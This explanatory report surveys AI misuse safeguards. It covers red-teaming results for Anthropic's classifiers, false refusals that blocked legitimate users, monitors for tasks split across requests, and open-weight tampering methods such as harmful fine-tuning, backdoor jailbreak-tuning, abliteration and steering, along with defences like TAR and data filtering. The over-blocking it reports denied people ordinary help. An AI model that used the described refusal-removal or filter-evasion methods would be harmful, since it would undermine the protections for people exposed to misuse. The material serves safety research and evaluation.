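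The researchers then paid people to attack each system. They counted a jailbreak as serious if a single technique got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, with the older pair set at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
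| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a combined check | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is the firmest result. The original 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use in practice. The final system refused 0.05% in a trial on a month of real traffic. If the older pair in the table cost about as much as the 2025 original, the new one would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model. Some of the refused requests may have been dangerous, but people who want help with weapons are presumably rare, so many of the refusals were probably mistakes.

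The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the older pair's rate, the testers would have found between three and four serious jailbreaks in as many attempts on the final system, so finding only one may be partly luck. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester got past the final system on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find jailbreaks that worked on all eight for the earlier two-stage system, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The paper also reports that a probe by itself let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, which the researchers say may be too low. Stored attacks are also easier to catch than attacks by people who keep adapting.

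For Fable 5, whose safeguards cover much more, the published evidence is more scattered. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help) in over 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. None of these figures measures an overall catch rate, which would depend on the attacks people try.

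False blocks are easier for the company to count. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it considered probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At first, the safeguards triggered in slightly under 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because sessions contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry rather than just weapons. The post-Amazon classifier then flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

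Customers complained. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs requests to different models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards in several steps:

- In early August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its testing, especially on everyday health questions.
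- At the end of August, Fable 5.1 arrived with 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the change came from allowing the model to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to develop ways of exploiting them.
- In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The company told users that the safeguards were as robust as before, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

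These percentages don't show how much more accurate the classifiers became. When Fable 5.1 began to help find vulnerabilities, requests that had counted as violations became legitimate, so the number of blocks would have fallen even if the classifiers had not improved. To judge the claim that robustness hasn't suffered, outsiders would need to see the same attacks run against both versions. The drop in blocks is still encouraging, because a safeguard that drives away legitimate users loses business and can do more serious harm to people who depend on the model.

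### Why the text does not settle the purpose

Even a better classifier can't always distinguish legitimate use from misuse, because the same text can serve both. The furniture shop might ask its model to write an ordinary customer service message: "Your wardrobe is delayed. Please confirm your address using the link below." A fraudster could send the same words to the same customers with a different link. The two uses differ only in who sends the message and where the link leads. People in the field call such material dual-use.

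Cybersecurity has many cases like this, because a program's owner can use a description of a flaw to repair it and an attacker can use the same description to break in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful, with finding vulnerabilities in the ambiguous group, and at launch it blocked both ambiguous and harmful requests. By letting Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities but not exploit them, the company drew its line between kinds of activity rather than between good and bad purposes. The line is workable, since writing an attack is further from ordinary defence than finding a flaw. But some defenders need to write attacks to check that a flaw is real or to persuade a manager to fix it.

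Checking who is using a model can resolve cases that the text of a request leaves unclear. Organisations can apply to use Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone fixes them. The product limits what these customers can do with the model. Misuse is still possible under both approaches, because a vetted organisation may have a dishonest employee and a code scanner works just as well on stolen code.

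Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. The fraudster might ask for a polite delivery notice in one conversation, a translation in another and a payment page in a third, each of which looks like a normal request from a small business. A filter that checks each request separately would have no reason to stop any of them. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives this as a reason for extra safeguards on the company's most capable models.

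### What the impossibility results prove

Two theoretical papers argue that filtering has limits that engineering cannot remove. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) draws on the well-known result in computer science that no procedure can correctly determine what every possible program will do when it runs. Language models can write programs, so no filter can always tell whether a program in an answer is harmful.

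The paper next argues that if a model can follow instructions well enough to write its answer in a code that the user can reverse but the filter can't, the filter can't determine what the answer means. The paper also argues that filtering is limited because a user can divide a forbidden task into pieces that a filter has good reason to allow, then assemble the results.

These arguments assume a filter that has to get every case right, and a model that is both able and willing to cooperate with the user. In practice, a provider can block any answer its filter can't interpret, though this also blocks some harmless answers. The argument from programs covers all possible programs, so it can't be used to estimate how often a filter will fail on the programs people actually ask for. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful. The argument from divided tasks is harder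 to answer in practice, because blocking all the harmless pieces would make the model useless.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter with less computing power than the model it protects, which is the usual arrangement because a filter as large as the model would be expensive. They prove that models can exist for which users can easily write harmful requests that no such filter can tell apart from harmless ones, although the model can act on them. They also describe a setting in which filtering the answers is impractical for similar reasons.

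The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve quickly. Most modern encryption depends on similar assumptions, so few people would reject the results on that ground. The first result shows that some models have this weakness, but not that any model on the market does. It also doesn't rule out that a filter as powerful as the model could work, or measure how much skill a real attacker would need. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that treat the model as a sealed box, and that a model's judgement has to be part of the model itself. That goes further than the theorems, but it is a reasonable lesson to draw from them.

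Anthropic's newest classifiers fit the theory only partly. The separate classifier that gives the second check is smaller than the model it protects, as in Ball and colleagues' setting, but the probe uses the model's own internal calculations. If the model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, the probe may be able to detect some trace of that meaning. This might explain why the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, and why Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by combining them. The probe doesn't help much with the delivery notice, since the model has no more information than the filter about who will send it.

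### Monitors that check a sequence of requests

A filter that checks several requests together is more likely to catch a harmful task split into steps. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built one for single conversations. They collected harmful tasks that had been split into innocent-looking steps, including questions, image requests and jobs for AI agents (models that carry out actions as well as answering). Models that would refuse the whole task often completed the steps. The researchers then added a separate, fairly small model as a monitor. After each new step, it assessed all the user's requests so far, and it could stop the conversation once they added up to something harmful.

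The monitor caught most of the divided tasks in the researchers' tests, and it kept working when they mixed unrelated requests in among the harmful steps. It also cost less to run than a large reasoning model, which matters because a monitor that rechecks the whole history at every step has more to process as a conversation grows. The researchers assembled the test tasks themselves, and an attacker who knew about the monitor might divide a task differently.

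Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, studied people who spread the steps of a task over many requests. They built tests from questions that leading models consistently refuse and weaker open-weight models can't answer well, so a person could gain by getting a strong model's help in pieces. They found that dividing the task did help such users, and they recommend "stateful" defences, which keep track of what a user has asked before.

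Casper and colleagues cite both papers as examples of the monitoring a provider can do when it controls access to a model. Even then, the provider has to link related requests. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time would process the fraudster's delivery notice, translation and payment page separately. A monitor that covers the whole account would check all three together, unless the fraudster opened three accounts or took one of the requests to another company. The three requests together still wouldn't prove fraud, because the furniture shop might make the same ones in a single week if it ran a sale abroad.

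A monitor that covers more requests catches more tasks split across them, but it also flags more innocent customers whose requests happen to form a suspicious pattern. It needs a record of earlier requests, so the provider, or somebody acting for it, has to store customers' conversations.

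## How modification removes restrictions from open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters that a provider would run around a hosted one. Developers can publish a filter with the weights, and Tse and colleagues think this still helps prevent accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated users. If the furniture shop ran an open-weight model with such a filter, the filter would probably stop some of the visitors who ask for fake delivery notices, but a dishonest employee with access to the shop's server could switch it off.

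An attacker who holds the weights can also make as many attempts as they like, since there is no account to close. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that some jailbreaks require the weights, because the attacker has to study the model's internal calculations to design them.

Without outside filters, the main restriction left is usually refusal training. A general-purpose model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from a huge body of text. Refusal training comes later and suppresses behaviour without removing that knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3 models by removing the refusals and then asking multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The models answered about as accurately as before. An attacker therefore only has to undo the refusal training, which takes much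 less work than teaching a model about weapons.

### Kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states so that its safeguards stop working. The most direct method is adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, and that the UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. A variant called jailbreak-tuning uses jailbreak prompt techniques in the training examples.

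Abliteration, or refusal ablation, removes refusals without any training. A model represents each piece of a text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in this space. An attacker can edit the weights so that the model no longer represents anything along that direction, which removes most of its tendency to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliteration took less computing power than fine-tuning and did less damage. Their abliterated models answered harmless trivia questions about as well as the originals, while the fine-tuned ones typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower, with smaller losses in larger models.

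Steering changes a model's internal states while it runs but not its stored weights, so anyone who inspected the attacker's copy would find the same file that the developer published. Steering requires control of the machine that runs the model, so customers of a hosted model ordinarily can't do it.

A model can also lose its safeguards by accident, for example if the furniture shop fine-tunes one on its old customer letters. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the damage can spread if such a model is published or offered as a service, because people with worse intentions could then exploit its weakened refusals. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can impair a model's safety, including quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines, and merging two models into one. A small business might do either to save money.

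Hosted models share part of this weakness if the provider sells fine-tuning. Gomes reports that Qi and colleagues also carried out their attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. OpenAI can still inspect the training data and withdraw the modified model, although attackers sometimes manage to disguise what they are doing. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights misses the real problem, which he identifies as fine-tuning itself.

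### How 21 models stood up to tampering

Studies of tampering long used different attacks and measures, which made their results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to compare many models on the same tests. It covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights each. Some are base models, which haven't had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Five are versions of one Llama assistant that other researchers had hardened against attack.

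The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. An answer scores highly if it complies and is specific and convincing. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

For each model and each of nine threats, the researchers tried about 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's exam score by more than a tenth. A model that began at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. They set this limit because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but gets most of it wrong. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% on the exam to 18%.

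| Threat | What it involves | Harmfulness after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning that plays the model's aims against each other | 0.84 on average |
| Full harmful fine-tuning | Retraining all the weights on harmful examples | 0.82 on average |
| Light harmful fine-tuning | Training a small add-on (LoRA) instead of all the weights | 0.81 on average |
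| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning tied to a hidden trigger | 0.79 on average |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning in more than one language | 0.76 on average |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | Harmful fine-tuning on requests in an altered style | 0.76 on average |
| Embedding attack | Changing internal states as the model runs | Comparatively mild in models of 7 to 8 billion weights |
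| Harmless fine-tuning, full and light (two threats) | Ordinary training with no harmful intent | Raised, but well below the malicious attacks |

At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, including the five hardened versions, and every model's worst score was above 0.74. This fits the judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that technical methods for reducing the risks of open weights remain immature. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score on 14 models, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, so an attacker loses little by using the simpler method.

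Harmless fine-tuning did damage, but less than malicious fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two harmless threats averaged 0.35, and the malicious ones averaged 0.85. Even 0.35 may be too high for the furniture shop, because Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result from many attempts, and the shop would probably train its model once.

The differences between families were small and inconsistent. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The finished Qwen3 assistants generally ended up slightly less harmful than their base versions, partly because they refused more often. The pattern reversed with Llama 3, whose assistants refused about as often as the base models after tampering but gave better answers to harmful requests. The training that made them more useful to ordinary people seems to have made them more useful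 to attackers too. Mistral's assistant already scored 0.64 before tampering, so there was less to remove.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a few checks on larger models. After light harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than the versions with 8 billion weights. Two models and at most two attacks are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that refusals are harder to remove from larger models.

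StrongREJECT does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a confident but unworkable recipe can still score highly. The MMLU-Pro limit rules out badly damaged models, but that exam tests general knowledge and reasoning rather than the skills a particular crime requires. The scores are therefore good evidence that tampering removes refusals, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the resulting models are.

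### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to account for knowledge as well as willingness. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying two rates: its accuracy on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and the share of openly harmful requests it complies with. The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when somebody removes the safeguards:

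safety gap = (accuracy × compliance after removal) − (accuracy × compliance before removal)

A model that refuses every question scores zero, however much it knows. A model that knows nothing but answers every question would still score about 0.25 by guessing among the four possible answers. To keep refusals from hiding knowledge, the researchers look at which answer the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

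The table gives an illustrative calculation based on their rounded biology results. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, and about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most intact models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and models without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The table applies 5% and 95% to both models, although each model's actual rates differed.

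| | 1 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Product with safeguards (accuracy × 0.05) | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Product without safeguards (accuracy × 0.95) | 0.523 | 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

In this example, removal works equally well on both models, but the gap is wider for the larger one because its refusals were blocking more knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap grew with size in both model families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Nearly all the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a developer that tested only the released versions would have found a small model and a very large one about equally safe.

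The measure probably understates how much size matters, because it includes lucky guesses. The largest Llama model beats guessing by 60 points, twice the smallest model's 30, but its score without safeguards is only about one and a half times as high.

The scores could also be too high for other reasons. The knowledge questions are harmless proxies for dangerous ones, on which a model might do worse. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of open-ended answers, a loss that multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure. Both model families date from 2024, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers, since larger models should know more.

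Few developers publish tests of this kind. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models' dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues, writing in 2026, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### Cost, skill and marginal risk

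A model that no longer refuses can still be hard to misuse, because the largest models need expensive machines and skilled people. Even with eight high-end processors, Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't use their own tools to remove the safeguards from the largest Llama model, and had to fine-tune a compressed copy separately. A fraudster working from a laptop would be unlikely to manage this.

A fraudster may not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and argue that the interaction between these groups matters most. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Many open-weight models already have "uncensored" versions in circulation.

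Ordinary users still have to run the model, and the cost of running the largest ones remains a serious barrier, though it is falling. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Developers also publish small and compressed models that run on ordinary computers. By the time a given level of ability becomes cheap to run, the best models will have improved, so cost mostly protects against the newest abilities, and only for a while.

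Making a model willing to help with unsafe requests is also much easier than making it more capable, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability to answer general science questions. The researchers then used OpenAI's best training methods to try to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

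Even this effort had mixed results. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable, with help from a web browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a skill that somebody trying to make a weapon would need. It barely improved at hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and giving up too early. Without hints, neither the modified model nor OpenAI's stronger closed model o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on whole networks.

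OpenAI found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse on nearly every test than o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On outside tests in biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 when both could browse the web. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

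This argument concerns marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. For much everyday misuse, another open-weight model adds almost no risk. Many models can already write a convincing fake delivery notice, so withholding one more would barely hinder a fraudster. Wallace and colleagues also judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

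OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its researchers tested their model more severely than other developers are known to have. They also compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with rivals that they hadn't fine-tuned in the same way, which would tend to make gpt-oss look worse than it was. But they may not have found the model's limits, because they used fairly simple tools and small sets of training examples. An attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out.

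A low marginal risk is a good reason not to worry much about a single release, but risk can still add up over a series of them. Suppose ten successive open-weight models each score four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the best available model would end up scoring 40 points higher than before. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Both proposals are sensible, but a developer that declines to publish on those grounds bears the whole burden of its restraint, while a rival may publish a similar model a month later.

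Marginal risk also depends on what the comparison includes and who the attacker is. Zhang (2026), in the master's project *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, notes that researchers often struggle to agree on a baseline. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before testing, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A stripped model might greatly help a patient person with no training in biology but add almost nothing for a state laboratory, and a single figure for marginal risk would hide that difference.

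Gomes goes further and claims that restricting open weights could make matters worse, because people who can't get a model legally might turn to informal channels or foreign providers, where nobody can audit what they do. This is possible, but Gomes's evidence concerns other restrictions. In one example, a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. In another, 69% of 302 surveyed cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples suggest that some people get round restrictions, but neither compares how much harm occurs with and without them.

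## Attempts to build lasting restrictions into the weights

Because refusals are easy to remove, some researchers have tried to build restrictions that persist after an attacker gets hold of the weights. No restriction can last forever, since an attacker with enough computing power and data could train a new model without it. Casper and colleagues conclude that a developer can at best make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble, so these methods can fairly be judged by how much work it takes to undo them. Researchers often measure that work in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

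### Training against simulated attacks

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a particular body of knowledge, such as the virology relevant to weapons. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's internal states towards random values when it processes hazardous text and holds them steady on ordinary text. The model then does badly on questions about the hazardous subject. But much of the knowledge seems to remain in the weights, because a little fine-tuning brings it back.

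Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make such safeguards last. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeats a cycle:

1. Choose several fine-tuning attacks at random and run each on a copy of the model.
2. Measure how far each attacked copy has recovered the forbidden ability.
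3. Work out how to change the original weights so that such attacks would recover less.
4. Make that change, together with one that protects the model's ordinary abilities.

The last two steps pursue a two-part objective:

minimise over θ: λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked copy is still bad at the forbidden task, and it is averaged over the simulated attacks. L_retain is low when the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal states on that text have barely changed. The two λ values are fixed multipliers that set how much each term counts.

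Calculating exactly how each original weight affects a copy after dozens of attack steps may not be feasible, so the researchers treat each attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They find the change that would improve the attacked copy and apply it to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. The researchers did best when they rewarded the attacked copy for being as unsure as possible about the next word of a hazardous text, which eventually held back the simulated attacker through all 64 steps. When they tried the more obvious choice of making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of a simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered.

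The test of TAR used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The final column of the table averages the scores from 26 fine-tuning attacks. Random guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Subject and method | General knowledge | Hazardous subject, before attack | Hazardous subject, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
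| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR clearly withstood these attacks better than RMU, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge. In biology, the general knowledge score fell by nearly 13 points, about 30% of its original margin over guessing. Few developers would want to release a model with that loss, and users who dislike it can download a competitor's model.

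The claims for TAR shrank between versions of the paper. The 2024 preprint of the same title, by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The version published at ICLR in 2025 claims resistance to hundreds, and gives 500 as an example of how many an attacker might be able to run. The attacks also seem to have become stronger. On average, they brought RMU's biology score back up to 57.7% in the preprint and 64.9% in the published version.

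TAR's resistance to attack is also inconsistent. Sarah Zhang's MIT graduate thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found that the same attack on a TAR model could succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. An average over many attacks can hide this, which matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

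Casper and colleagues report a similar pattern across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Those that hold longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. The paper suggests that training against a wider variety of attacks might help, but that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove after the main training.

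### Defended models under attacks without fine-tuning

TAR's training simulates only one kind of attack, and an attacker can use another. In 2026, researchers began to test defended models against attacks that need fewer resources and no fine-tuning, and the defences did badly.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. SEAM is meant to train the model so that any change to its weights that makes it better at harmful tasks also makes it worse at ordinary ones. An attacker who fine-tunes the model for harmful tasks should then end up with one that no longer refuses them but is too degraded to be useful.

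Neither defence did much to stop attackers who did no fine-tuning. Their attacks raised the share of harmful requests that the defended models answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. TAR held up better than SEAM, whose largest model answered more than 90% of the requests in two of the three tests. Both defences generally made the models worse at following harmless instructions. When Kuo and colleagues also trained models against one of these attacks, attack success rates fell by 10% to 20%.

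These figures somewhat favor the attacker, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any one of many attempts worked. They also trained their own copies of TAR with simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, which may have made it weaker than training with longer attacks would. And they tested the version of TAR meant to preserve refusals, not the one that suppresses weapons knowledge. But real attackers can also make many attempts, and the gap between 10% and 96% is far too large for these caveats to explain.

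*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar result for three more models. One had a self-destructing defence, and another came from a developer that had tried to build safety into the main training. Attacks that did not change the stored weights substantially increased harmful answers on the safety tests. The paper recommends that developers test for tampering with prompts, internal states and weights before release, since a safeguard against one kind may do nothing against the others.

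Kuo and colleagues offer a convincing explanation, which is that these defences, like refusal training, leave the harmful knowledge in the model.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer could try never to teach the model dangerous material in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this using biology knowledge as a proxy for weapons knowledge. The paper was a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

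The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then assessed the rest, and the researchers removed those it judged hazardous. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had caught, between 8% and 10% of the total.

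The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. The models trained on filtered text scored no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, in which they could not compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects.

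The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

| What the researchers tried | Models with filtered training data | Models with circuit breaking only |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | The hazardous knowledge did not return | The defence soon stopped working |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
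| Putting a passage with the answer in the prompt | Answered well | Largely failed to answer |
| Fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt | Answered | Answered |

The first row would matter most to the furniture shop, because a filtered model fine-tuned on the shop's old customer letters would not relearn virology by accident. No defence withstood the combination in the last row, not even filtering and circuit breaking together.

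The 10,000-step attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker could now undo the safeguard for less than $100, given suitable data and the skill to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the data may be the main obstacle, since the hazardous-biology texts and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to collect, but they say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data affects the strength of an attack.

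Filtering fails when the prompt contains the relevant passages because it removes facts but leaves the ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert could answer from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries, a realistic situation because many AI products can search the web. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That is fair for single facts, but less so for a plan that draws on fifty papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks the knowledge might also search poorly, though they know of no direct test on large models.

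For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could filter the training data and then give trusted biologists a version connected to a database of the missing material. Everyone else would get the filtered model without the database.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached 50% on the standard biology test, and never turned them into chat assistants. They acknowledge that a better attack might have worked sooner. Casper and O'Brien led both this work and the wider survey of open problems, so the survey's favourable view of filtering is not independent. The same is true of the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which lists the two most important techniques for open weights as filtering and a full audit of the model, including tests of what it can do after hostile fine-tuning.

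### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI tried something similar with gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material before training and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had learned from the full biology datasets, after training both to stop refusing. Gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, which suggests that halving the data had hardly any effect. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

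The two results conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that mentioned their subject, whereas a model that loses half its biology texts can still learn textbook facts from the other half, because such facts appear in many places. Most of OpenAI's biology tests also contained no openly harmful material, so they may be weak evidence about the effect of filtering the most hazardous texts, which OpenAI's filters targeted more directly. Casper and colleagues think that success may depend on such details. They add that comparison is difficult because developers rarely publish how much they filtered.

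Models can learn from very small remnants of a topic in their training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page on cheese would lose only a sentence about disease. They removed medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology.

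Filtering tokens left the researchers' largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, only as skilled with medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exams and gave useless advice, in one case explaining at length that a red eye is a serious condition caused by "a combination of factors". It could still recognize medical questions, and when the researchers trained it to refuse them, it learned to do so better than the unfiltered model.

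Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But the largest model here is still very small by current standards, and the researchers removed medical ability.

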